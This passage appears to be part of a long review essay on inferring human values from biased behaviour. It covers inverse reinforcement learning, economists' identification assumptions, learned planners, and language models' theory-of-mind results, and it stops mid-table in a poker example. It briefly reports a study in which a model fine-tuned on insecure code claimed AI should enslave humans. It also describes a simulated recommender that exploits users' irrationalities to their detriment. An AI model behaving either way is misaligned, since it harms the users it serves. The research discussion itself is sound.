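The first two assumptions leave no room for systematic mistakes, such as those of the daily smoker who wants to quit. Adding named biases helps if the list includes the right ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Psychologists call this kind of underestimate the planning fallacy. An algorithm that accounts only for impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An assistant acting on that conclusion could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

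*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends assuming limited computation instead, because any list of biases may omit important ones. On this view, called *resource rationality*, people make good use of their limited time and thought, and many biases are shortcuts. If planning takes Ana more effort when she is tired, the algorithm would treat her breakfast choice as better evidence of her values than her evening one. But choosing fruit over cake takes hardly any computation, and Ana may know that the cake is a mistake as she cuts it, so limited computation may not explain her choice.

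Rawat and Rust describe a model of this kind that researchers applied to people commenting on YouTube. Each person decides how closely to attend, which takes effort, and then acts on what they noticed. The algorithm infers both the person's rewards and how much effort attention takes. Rawat and Rust add that there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who reason imperfectly.

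### What economists assume

Econometricians had run into a similar problem by the early 1990s. They infer preferences from sequences of choices, assuming that people maximise their expected reward. This assumption rules out weak will and needless scruples, but the rewards are still unidentifiable because the economist also doesn't know what people believe or how patient they are.

Suppose Ana is either rested or tired at each meal and chooses between cake and another food. Her policy consists of two numbers, the chance that she takes cake when rested and the chance when tired. A full explanation of that policy needs nine numbers: four rewards, a discount factor, and four beliefs about how likely each food is to leave her tired at the next meal.

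Rawat and Rust give a trivial solution that always works, which is to set each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. If Ana eats cake on nine evenings out of ten and fruit on the other, cake gets ln 0.9, or about −0.11, and fruit gets ln 0.1, or about −2.30. A noisily rational person with these rewards would behave exactly as Ana does. This is the economists' counterpart of the greedy pair, in which Ana wants to do just what she does.

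Economists rule out such solutions with further restrictions. They often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and often treat the discount factor as known. They may also require rewards to follow a formula with only a few unknown numbers, or observe the same person in a second, sufficiently different environment.

Another common restriction is an *anchor action*, whose reward the economist claims to know in every situation. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, the anchor was to stop reading, with a reward of 0. Rawat and Rust warn that this kind of assumption is far from harmless. Suppose an algorithm sets the value of skipping dinner at 0 and infers that cake for dinner is worth 2 to Ana. If skipping dinner is actually worth −3 because it leaves her hungry, the cake is worth −1, and she eats it only to avoid hunger. The algorithm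 would still predict her dinners perfectly, but a service that relied on it and brought her cake when she wasn't hungry would make her worse off.

Economists and machine-learning researchers also use the same formula for noisy choice, but many algorithms treat the noise as error, while economists treat it as reasons that the person knows and the observer can't see. Suppose Ana chooses fruit over cake on nine mornings out of ten. By the formula, fruit is worth about 2.2 more to her on average. If the tenth morning is a slip, taking cake off the breakfast table leaves her about 0.22 a day better off. If she had a hidden reason for the cake, and such reasons follow the distribution that economists usually assume, removing it leaves her about 0.11 a day worse off. The data and the formula are the same, so whether the flatmate would help Ana by removing the cake depends only on how the noise is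 interpreted.

### Using bets to find mistaken beliefs

Economists can sometimes reverse the problem and infer people's beliefs from what they are known to want. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game. That assumption, along with some restrictions on the form the beliefs could take, let them estimate what servers believed about their chances with each type of serve. They attributed suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs.

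The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a more general method in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007). They argued that an observer can often distinguish mistaken beliefs from unusual tastes by how someone bets.

Suppose Ana passes over the fruit bowl and takes cake. She may prefer cake, or she may think the fruit has gone bad. The flatmate offers her a choice between €10 if the fruit is bad and some other sum if it is good. Ana is indifferent when the other sum is €30. If she cares only about her expected winnings, her probability q that the fruit is bad satisfies 10q = 30(1 − q), so q is 0.75, which is far too high if only one piece in ten is bad.

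The flatmate can then work out what Ana would choose if she knew the true probability. Suppose good fruit is worth 4 to her, bad fruit −2 and cake 1. Under Ana's belief, fruit has an expected value of 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 2 = −0.5, so she takes the cake. Under the true probability, its expected value is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 2 = 3.4, so she would be better off with fruit.

The bet is useful because hardly anyone doubts that Ana prefers more money to less. But this is a normative assumption, and if Ana were trying to lose, she would make the same bets while believing the opposite. The method also finds only mistakes about facts. If Ana knows that the fruit is good and eats cake because she is tired, no bet on the fruit will show whether choosing the cake was a lapse.

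### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could learn the planner instead of having programmers specify it. They simulated people walking through 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some walkers planned optimally, while others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and each type also had a version that made random errors. A neural network served as the planner. It took a maze and a reward function and returned a policy, so the researchers could adjust either the network or the rewards until the policy matched the walkers' behaviour.

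The theorem implies that this can't work without further assumptions, and Shah and colleagues tried two. In one version, the algorithm learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards and then inferred the rewards for another 1,000. In the other, it knew no rewards but began with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner. They scored each version by planning optimally for the inferred rewards and measuring what share of the maximum true reward those plans earned, averaged over all the types of walker.

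| Method | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume optimal planning | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner, starting from nothing | 2.6% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but only with help. The stronger kind of help, known rewards, would be hard to get for real people because someone would first have to know what those people wanted.

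The last row may be the clearest demonstration of the theorem in practice. After watching optimal walkers, the version that started from nothing correctly predicted 72% of their moves in mazes with the same rewards but different walls, while the version that started from an optimal planner predicted only 64%. Yet the first version had learned almost nothing useful about what the walkers wanted, so a programmer who chose between the two by testing their predictions would have chosen the wrong one.

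The neural network also planned less accurately than an exact planning method. With optimal walkers, the exact method earned 98.1% of the possible reward, while the network that had learned from known rewards earned about 87%. The exact method assumed optimal planning, yet it earned more than 87% with every type of biased walker that made no random errors. Shah and colleagues suggest that mistakes mattered little in this task, because an algorithm that finds the single best square can go there and stay. With walkers whose only fault was random error, the exact method earned 8.7%.

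### When errors are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the observer knows how the person errs. They used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function. If they had asked real people for it, they would have had to assume something about how accurate the answers were.

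The researchers simulated people who chose actions by calculating each action's long-term value, and they introduced each bias by changing one part of that calculation. For example, an optimist overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and a short-sighted person ignored everything beyond a few steps. In random environments with 64 possible reward functions, every bias except a distorted view of gains and losses had at least one strength at which inference was more accurate than it was with full rationality.

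Rational people who want different things may act the same way. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, cars that planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward function was. Cars that planned only three or five steps ahead also merged, unless their reward function gave speed a lot of weight, in which case they overtook by driving off the road.

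Chan and colleagues measured accuracy by *log loss*, which is −ln of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward function, so lower is better. An observer who has no information about which of the four reward functions is true has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. Watching the far-sighted cars reduced this only to 1.383. Watching the most short-sighted cars reduced it to 0.690, about as good as narrowing four possibilities down to two.

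Ana's lapses could be informative in the same way. If she never gave in, she would eat fruit every evening whether cake tempted her a little or a lot. The evenings when she gives in show how much she enjoys cake, if the observer already knows they are lapses.

Chan and colleagues found that wrongly treating biased people as noisily rational could make an observer's inferences less accurate than its prior, the beliefs it held before watching them. In one case, a short-sighted walker headed for a small reward because it couldn't see a larger one further away. The observer concluded that the nearby reward must be nearly as good as the distant one.

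This seems to conflict with the success of the optimal-planning assumption in Shah's mazes, but the two studies measured different things. Shah and colleagues asked only whether the inferred rewards led to a good square. Log loss penalises an observer for being confident in the wrong reward function. With 64 possibilities, an observer who gives the truth a probability of one in a thousand has a log loss of 6.9, which is worse than the prior's log loss of about 4.2.

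Observers who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength were often much more accurate than those who assumed noisy rationality. Chan and colleagues even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. But neither study included real people, whose errors come in unknown mixtures.

### How accurate the model needs to be

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so programmers need to know how much a small error matters. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small, maliciously chosen error in the model can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the reward error is at most proportional to the model error, so better models of people should lead to better inferences.

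A small error in modeling rare choices can cause a large error in inferred preferences. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, someone who takes the worse of two options once in a thousand times values the better one about 6.9 more. For someone who takes it once in a million times, the difference is 13.8. Both people take the better option at least 99.9% of the time, yet the second seems to care twice as much. If accidents unrelated to preference, such as a slip of the hand, caused one wrong choice in a thousand, an observer who ignored them would underestimate how much the second person cares.

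Skalse and Abate reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). If an observer assumes noisy rationality and gets the size of β wrong but its sign right, little harm is done, because the error only rescales the inferred rewards. But if the observer is even slightly wrong about how a person discounts the future, or about where actions lead, the inferred rewards can in the worst case lead to the wrong policy. Typical errors may do much less damage. Still, psychologists disagree about how people discount the future, so an observer is unlikely to get it exactly right.

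### People who are still learning

All these results assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked in 2026 what an observer can infer about someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The observer sees this person's choices but not the rewards the person learns from.

The first case is a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks towards zero. An observer can identify this learner's best action simply by guessing that it is whichever action the learner took last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most the learner's total loss plus 1.

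The observer can't learn much else. Suppose someone can choose from ten teas and drinks mint every day. She may like only mint, or she may like all ten equally, and either way she has no regrets. The observer's estimate of her preferences can't be close to both possibilities, so in at least one case it stays wrong by a fixed amount however long the observer watches. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this argument to prove that no method can guarantee learning the full reward function of a no-regret learner.

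A noisily rational learner reveals more, because she sometimes picks the other teas, and picks the ones she likes better more often. From how often she picks each tea, the observer can calculate which rewards would produce those frequencies. If she drinks mint 75% of the time and camomile 25%, and β is 1, her reward for mint is higher than her reward for camomile by ln 3, or about 1.1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks over time as long as the learner's own estimates improve quickly enough. The guarantee is weaker when she chooses some option very rarely, for much the same reason that rare choices caused trouble above. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave two conjectures about other measures of error unproved.

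In both models, the learner eventually gets things right. The noisily rational learner's estimates must approach her true rewards, and the observer must know β. Someone who has wrongly believed for twenty years that cake is bad for her isn't this kind of learner, so the guarantee doesn't cover her. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that noisy rationality doesn't represent the limits of human reasoning, because choosing this way requires an exact estimate of every option's value.

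### The programmers' own judgement

A team can write assumptions about human error into a system without stating them. In Armstrong's example of a clickbait detector, the programmers use their own judgement at every stage. They choose the first examples and train a neural network to find posts that people engage with in a similar way. They then sort the results into clickbait and everything else, retrain the network and repeat. They occasionally audit what it flags and remove features that look accidental.

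Whenever programmers label a post clickbait, they assume that clicking on it was a mistake. Gorman and Armstrong point out that programmers may add such assumptions without realising it, by correcting "obvious" errors or attaching "obvious" labels.

Someone building a detector for photographs of dogs also labels examples by eye, but Armstrong thinks "dog" has a fairly objective definition, so corrections move that detector towards a fixed target. In his view, our sense of what other people really want is a mix of evolved shortcuts that don't form a single natural category. He therefore expects a detector for preferences to do badly in new situations until programmers patch it with further judgements.

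He argues for this without an experiment, and his argument may overstate the contrast, since people also learn to recognise jokes and sarcasm without an objective definition. But the danger is real when two explanations of the labels agree on all the training examples. Suppose the programmers have flagged only teasing headlines that led to empty articles. A detector trained on these may have learned to spot either teasing headlines or empty articles, and these two rules would classify differently a teasing headline about a product recall that readers are glad to know about.

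Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues describe the more general difficulty in *The Inversion Problem* (2023). Designers often train an algorithm to predict behaviour when they want to know about a state of mind. A recommender system predicts clicks, though its designers hope to learn what people prefer. An algorithm that imitates radiologists predicts the diagnoses they give on the spot, including when they are tired, though a hospital would want their considered judgement. To infer the state of mind from behaviour, designers need a theory of how the state of mind produces the behaviour.

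Collecting more clicks doesn't supply that theory. Gorman and Armstrong mention a study of "negative engagement", in which people clicked more because they had trouble finding what they wanted. A system that maximised clicks would have made searching harder.

### Inferring values from other values

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more hopeful about unfamiliar situations. Even an algorithm that interprets every action correctly will see people react to only a small part of what they care about. Hardly anyone has had the chance to show that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom. Yet we can all guess how a stranger would feel about it, because a scorpion threatens other things that people value, such as their health.

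De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines should make the same kind of inference. The value of an outcome is then its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things the person values:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of outcome o, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is how much o changes the expected value, under the person's own beliefs, of whether xᵢ happens. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. The impact of the vaccine is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5. If the injection itself is worth −0.2 to her, being vaccinated is worth 1.3. If she believed she was already immune, the vaccination would be worth −0.2 and she wouldn't get it.

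Standard inverse reinforcement learning might infer from Miriam's visit to the clinic that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It could then keep booking appointments for a vaccine that had stopped working. An algorithm that correctly modelled her reason for going would stop, and it could also infer that she would like her colleagues to stay at home when they have flu.

The proposal still needs a normative assumption, because reversing the sign of everything that Miriam values intrinsically also reverses the value the formula gives to everything else. But it lets an algorithm infer much more from a single assumption. An algorithm told that Miriam dislikes being ill can work out the sign of many of her other values. If that assumption is wrong, the error would spread to those values too. De Font-Reaulx argues for the proposal philosophically but doesn't test it, and he leaves open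 what a machine should do about values that rest on false beliefs, such as a smoker's belief that smoking is harmless.

### Exploiting what the algorithm has learned

An algorithm that can distinguish people's wants from their weaknesses can also take advantage of the weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong illustrate this with a simulated recommender system that offers each of 150 users one video a day, chosen from 1,000. Every video has five features that bear on what users want, such as genre, and five that exploit their irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The closer a video is to a user on both sets of features, the more likely the user is to watch it to the end:

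P(watches to the end) = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's susceptibilities. The video's value to the user depends only on Δ_R and equals 10 − 100Δ_R², where 0 is the value of doing something else.

Two invented videos show the conflict. The first has Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.70. The user has a 47% chance of finishing it, and it is worth 5. The second suits the user less but has better tricks, with Δ_R² = 0.12 and Δ_p² = 0.13. The user has a 78% chance of finishing it, and it is worth −2. A system that maximises completed videos will choose the second.

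In the simulation, a system given its users' preferences and irrationalities, and designed to get them to finish videos, succeeded about 77% of the time and left them with an average value of about −2.4. When a system always chose the video each user would most prefer, users finished only 46% of the time, but the average value was about +3. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that giving an AI knowledge of people's irrationalities is more dangerous than giving it knowledge of their values, and that it would be better to teach it values directly than to have it learn biases and deduce values from them.

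The simulation supports a narrower conclusion, because the harm came from the system's goal. Withholding information about people's irrationalities from a system with that goal only delayed the damage. The system that began with only the users' preferences did the least harm at first, but it learned their weaknesses from which videos they finished, and its results moved towards those of the system given all the information at the start.

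## Language models as a source of human assumptions

Programmers may not have to write every assumption about human error, because people have already written down many of them. A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. In novels, advice columns and forum posts, people often explain what someone wanted and where they went wrong. To predict such text well, a model has to learn which explanations usually follow which actions.

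### What text adds to other behaviour

Suppose that in a story, Ana resolves to eat better, then comes home late and finishes the cake. The next sentence is much more likely to say that she felt guilty than that she was proud of overcoming her reluctance to eat it. A model that predicts this has learned something about which lapses people expect of each other. The model's training text also contains cultural scripts for diets and birthdays, and people's remarks about their own regrets. A model can therefore learn prior assumptions, cultural scripts and testimony together, though this doesn't give it a mind like Ana's.

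This is consistent with the theorem, because writing is behaviour too. A model that predicted all text perfectly would predict that nearly everyone calls the evening cake a lapse, but someone would still have to assume that people are mostly sincere and right about such things. The approach is attractive because developers could make this assumption once and get millions of particular judgements from it, including many that no programmer would think to list.

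*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives an example of how much people take for granted when they interpret a choice. If a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, we assume that she liked the small classes, not that she wanted a university whose name comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard statistical model of choice provides no basis for favouring either explanation, but a language model asked to explain the choice will usually give the sensible one.

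### Stating an assumption and using it

A language model that can generate an explanation of why people eat cake at night doesn't necessarily use that knowledge when it learns from examples or chooses an action. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained a language model further on insecure computer code. The model began to produce malicious responses on subjects unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humans. Most people would probably have attributed the insecure code to carelessness, and the original model might have given the same explanation if asked. But further training only adjusts the network's internal numbers to fit the examples, and nothing in that procedure favours the explanation the model would give in words.

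Wojtowicz and colleagues try to make a preference model use the explanations that a language model can state. The usual preference model turns each option into a long list of numbers, 4,096 in their case, and gives each number a weight that stands for how much the person cares about it. If δ is the difference between the lists for options a and b, and θ is the list of weights, then

P(chooses a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·δ))

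This is noisy rationality for two options. After 20 choices, an algorithm has 20 data points for estimating 4,096 weights, so countless sets of weights fit equally well. A person who picks *The Color Purple* over *Meet the Spartans* might want an emotional film, dislike parodies or prefer films from the 1980s.

The method narrows this down in five steps:

1. It draws 100 pairs of options from a domain such as films, some pairs similar and some very different.
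2. For each pair, a language model gives five reasons for choosing one option and five for choosing the other.
3. The language model groups the reasons into themes and condenses them into ten or fifteen dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends. The ten for films include emotional depth, humour and suspense.
4. The language model compares options on each dimension, for example by judging which of two films is more suspenseful, and a statistical procedure turns these judgements into scores.
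5. For each dimension, the method finds the direction in the space of 4,096 numbers that best predicts the scores.

The preference model then uses only differences along these dimensions, so with ten dimensions it has ten weights to estimate. Suppose one film scores 2 higher than another on emotional depth and 1 lower on action, and a viewer's weights are 0.8 for emotional depth and 0.5 for action. The first film's advantage is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.1, and the viewer chooses it with a probability of 0.75.

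People can also correct the model as it learns. After each choice, it shows them three inferences, such as "you love emotional depth". In one version they confirm or remove each inference, and in another they can change its level on a five-point scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The algorithm then moves its weights closer to their answers.

### Better predictions, and a question nobody asked

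Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two preregistered experiments, in which each participant made 20 choices. In one, 450 people chose between options in moral dilemmas, and in the other, 449 people chose between films. The researchers predicted each of a person's choices from the other 19. The table gives the gains in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
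|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions, against ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding inferences people could confirm or remove, against named dimensions alone | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding inferences people could re-rate, against named dimensions alone | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All the gains are statistically reliable, unlike the one loss. But the researchers chose the algorithm's settings after the experiments, using those that worked best for other participants. With the settings used during the experiments, the named dimensions still helped (by 7.3 and 4.6 points), while people's corrections added between 0.1 and 1.8 points, and only the 1.8-point gain was statistically reliable.

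Random directions are also a weak baseline. Wojtowicz and colleagues tried another set of ten directions, chosen by a standard technique that finds where the options differ most and uses no human reasons. The named dimensions predicted better than these for dilemmas but about as well for films. At least for films, then, most of the gain seems to come from having ten well-chosen directions of any kind, and the human reasons mainly make the result readable.

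In both experiments, participants who had corrected the inferences preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to one that ignored their corrections, by 0.47 to 1.37 points on a six-point scale centred on zero. The film viewers who could only confirm or remove inferences preferred their summary by 1.07 points, although their corrections hadn't made the predictions any more accurate. People can evidently approve of a description of themselves for reasons other than its accuracy.

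The method reduces ambiguity about which features of an option led someone to choose it, but leaves open whether the choice was a mistake. One of the dimensions for moral dilemmas runs from "spontaneous spending" to "financially prudent", and the typical spontaneous spender is described as someone who "values immediate pleasure over financial security". A man who overspends whenever he is tired, and regrets it every time, would get this description. He could delete the inference, but the deletion wouldn't show whether he did so because the inference misdescribed his choice or because the choice was a lapse.

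This limitation arises partly because the researchers asked the language model which preferences might lead people to choose each option, but not what mistakes people might make in choosing. The model could probably have listed those mistakes just as fluently. Adding dimensions for likely mistakes would bring the method closer to Ana's problem, but someone would then have to decide whether to count a choice as evidence of a mistake or of a preference.

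### Expecting people to be too rational

If developers are going to ask language models about human error, it matters how much error the models predict. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, problems from a large record of human gambling choices and had them predict which of two gambles a person would choose.

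When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting which gambles people would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble that pays more on average. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule and a moderate 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. More capable models tended to predict more rational choices, and the smallest model's predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with the rule. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict how monkeys would choose, and those predictions were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions for people were.

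They then gave the language models the 47 choices between sets of sweets or electric shocks that Jern and colleagues had shown to students. GPT-4o's rankings of how strongly each choice revealed a preference correlated with the students' rankings at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. For shocks, GPT-4o's rankings were closer to the students' than to any rational model's, with which they correlated at 0.74 at most. So where people depart from the textbook way of interpreting a choice, GPT-4o seems to depart from it similarly.

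Liu and colleagues conclude that language models share people's expectation that others will act rationally. This fits the results with sweets and shocks, where nobody could give in to temptation. It fits less well with the study in which people looked at a map and inferred that a character had given in to temptation at a donut shop. People seem to expect rationality until a situation reminds them of a familiar weakness. A language model may well do the same. It would then classify Ana's cake as a lapse, but might treat a less familiar kind of mistake as a preference.

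The models in that study are now more than two years old. Studies of newer models mostly examine the models' own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models trained to reason before they answer maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models answer questions about preferences more like people do, while the largest advanced models often answer questions about beliefs rationally. The two findings may differ because of the tasks used. Neither shows what a model predicts other people will do, but they bear on whether a model could simulate a person by using its own choices as a guide.

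A flatmate can simulate Ana only if her own planner is similar enough to Ana's. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested whether language models weigh things as people do. They asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between a standard and a premium version of a product, and described the purchase as either a treat or a routine replacement. On average, the models chose the premium version more than twice as often when the purchase was described as a treat. People's choices shift in the same direction.

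A theory of human choice explains this shift by saying that people who think of jam as a luxury care more about quality and less about price. Sun and colleagues could check this in ten of the models, with five kinds of wording each. Only 26% of the combinations showed both changes, and 12% showed the reverse of both. A service that used such a model to stand in for a shopper might correctly predict that she buys the expensive jam at a farm shop, and still be wrong about whether a higher price would put her off. (Sun and colleagues compared the models with the theory and earlier research on shoppers, so some of the mismatch could be the theory's fault.)

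Language models also differ from people in choices that affect others. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that models share money more fairly than people do and cooperate more in versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and that such differences persist across model generations and ways of prompting. Inferring a model's own preferences from its choices also raises the problem of separating values from rationality. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates models' preferences and decision errors together, which improves predictions, but reports that this doesn't establish a unique separation between them.

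### False beliefs in familiar and altered stories

Psychologists use *false-belief tasks* to test whether someone can keep track of what another person believes. In a typical story, John puts a book in a box and leaves, and then someone else moves the book to a basket. A listener who understands that John didn't see the move will expect him to look in the box.

The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how quickly opinions about models' performance on these tasks shifted. Michal Kosinski had an assistant write 40 new tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised them, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. But Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 that small changes to the tasks could make the earlier GPT-3.5 fail. In one classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. When Ullman changed such stories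 so that the character would no longer be mistaken, GPT-3.5 often still attributed the false belief to them.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories on Ullman's principles for models that reason before answering, including GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude. These models coped with changes much better. Two of the altered stories still caused errors, and Claude called one of them a "classic false belief task", which suggests that it recognised the usual plot and overlooked the change. De Haan and colleagues think that the newer models have become more reliable at finding the right answer and haven't acquired a new way of reasoning about minds.

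In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) asked how much of this ability a learner could get from text alone. They gave 41 openly available models 192 short passages like the one about John and compared the probabilities each model assigned to "box" and "basket". In 14 models, these probabilities depended on whether John had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the 613 people who read the same passages.

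Both people and models were also more likely to complete the last sentence as if John had a false belief when it began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the". This effect in people was within the range found in the models, so people could in principle have learned it from patterns in language. But whether John had seen the move affected people more than it affected any of the models. Trott and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language, as these models capture them, explain only part of what people do. The models were small by current standards, and accuracy rose by about 8 points with each tenfold increase in size, so a much larger model might narrow the gap.

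Even a model that identifies a person's belief correctly may fail to use it to predict their behaviour. Suppose Ana buys a sealed cake that has gone mouldy inside. A model could say that she doesn't know about the mould and still predict that she will return the cake to the shelf. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) measured this gap in three fairly small models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B recognised what characters knew or didn't know 99.4% of the time but predicted what they would do only 28.9% of the time. Random guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%, so the model was making a systematic mistake.

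An observer with this fault would also misjudge what people want. If it expects Ana to act on facts she doesn't know and she buys the mouldy cake, it has to conclude that she likes mould or doesn't mind it.

Saxena and colleagues closed much of the gap. Reminding Llama of the character's state of mind raised its accuracy to 63.2%, and adding a little training on a solved example raised it to 69.7%. But showing the model a solved example without training it raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 66.0% while lowering its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. The second task is closer to what the flatmate needs, since she wants to know whether the cake was a mistake.

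Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found a related gap in models navigating simple grid worlds described in text. The models often represented where things were and which moves were valuable more reliably than they acted on this information. The gap may shrink as models improve. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that the probabilities a model states predict its decisions only loosely in weaker models but much more closely in strong ones.

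Some things that are still difficult for models are also difficult for people. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), people and models had to plan and act to create particular beliefs in others, and creating a false belief was significantly harder for both than creating a true one.

### Have the human supports been transferred?

An optimist could say that language models now have most of what people use to interpret each other. They rank choices much as students do, explain why someone eats cake in the evening as readily as people do, and increasingly cope with unfamiliar versions of old stories. A sceptic could apply Armstrong's objection to the clickbait detector on a larger scale, and reply that the models reproduce common judgements and will fail where people have written little or where the usual explanation doesn't apply.

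The evidence favours the optimist in familiar cases described in words. It is weaker when a model has to act on what it can state, although the worst results come from small models. The stories in false-belief tests determine the right answers, but nobody can look up whether Ana's cake was a mistake, so a model could pass every such test and still be unable to tell a lapse from something a person wants.

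Models can also copy a mistake that a text describes as a mistake. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and an older Qwen model from Alibaba summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The stronger the bias a summary reported in people, the more strongly the models showed it in their own choices, even though the research presented it as a bias. The instructions told the models to answer using only the information provided, which came close to asking them to copy it. Still, a model that adopts an error after reading about it may also fail to separate people's wants from their errors when it learns from their behaviour.

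In another experiment, the models read that people preferred 12 units of one invented currency to 11 of another of equal value. This choice reveals almost nothing about which currency people prefer, since anyone would take the larger amount. Both models still went on to favour the first currency. They had also read that people "tend to treat [the currencies] differently", so a human reader might have drawn the same conclusion. But the flatmate, seeing Ana take two slices of pie over one slice of cake, would probably not conclude that Ana prefers pie.

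Cultural differences are a harder test, because the training text covers some cultures much more than others. Joan Miller found people in Mysore who explained the lawyer's departure from the hospital by his duty to his client. Kannada is the main language there, and the web contains far less of it than English. A model trained mostly on American explanations may be more likely to call the lawyer ambitious. It may also have learned the Indian explanation but give it only when someone mentions India. Silence is another problem, because when an Iranian mother decides to say nothing about a child's misbehaviour, there is little for anyone to write down.

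The dimensions that Wojtowicz and colleagues obtained from a language model show how such assumptions could enter a preference model. Their prompt asked the language model to imagine a large and diverse group of people. One resulting dimension for moral dilemmas runs from "individualistic" actions, which put personal goals first, to "collectivist" ones, which put the group first. An Asian-American child who works hardest on the puzzle her mother chose fits neither end, because pleasing her mother is her personal goal. The researchers acknowledge that the dimensions may inherit the language model's biases, and they didn't check the dimensions against an independent list.

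A language model that perfectly absorbed a culture's assumptions would also absorb its errors. For example, a model trained only on American text from before 1973 would probably explain a man's love for another man as an illness. Some writers in that text would have disagreed, but the model could learn to predict what both sides would write without learning which side was right.

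## Looking inside the mind, or building a machine like it

Language models learn only from behaviour, but how a brain produces behaviour is also evidence, which the theorem leaves out. Two agents can act alike in every situation and still compute their actions differently, and seeing those computations may give an observer reason to think the agents want different things.

### Four poker programs

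Armstrong's main example is the poker game between Alice and Bob, which he first described in *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*. Alice has a strong hand, Bob looks confident, and she may want either to win his money or to flatter him by losing.

In *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*, Armstrong writes Alice as a short program that estimates her chance of winning:

P_win = a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₂

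Here h₁ is her chance of winning based on the cards, assuming Bob's hand is random, and h₂ is her chance based on Bob's behaviour. The parameter a sets how much weight each gets. The program then compares P_win with 0.5. Suppose h₁ is 0.95 and h₂ is 0.2.

| Weight | Rule | P_win | Action | Natural description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | Call if above 0.5 | 0.95 | Call | Wants money, expects to win |
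| a = 0 | Call if below 0.5 | 0.2 | Call | Wants Bob, expects to lose |
| a = 0 | Call if above 0.5 | 0.2 | Fold | Wants money, expects to lose |
| a = 1 | Call if below 0.5 | 0.95 | Fold | Wants Bob, expects to win |

(Armstrong writes that h₂ rises when Bob looks confident, but the example works only if it falls.)

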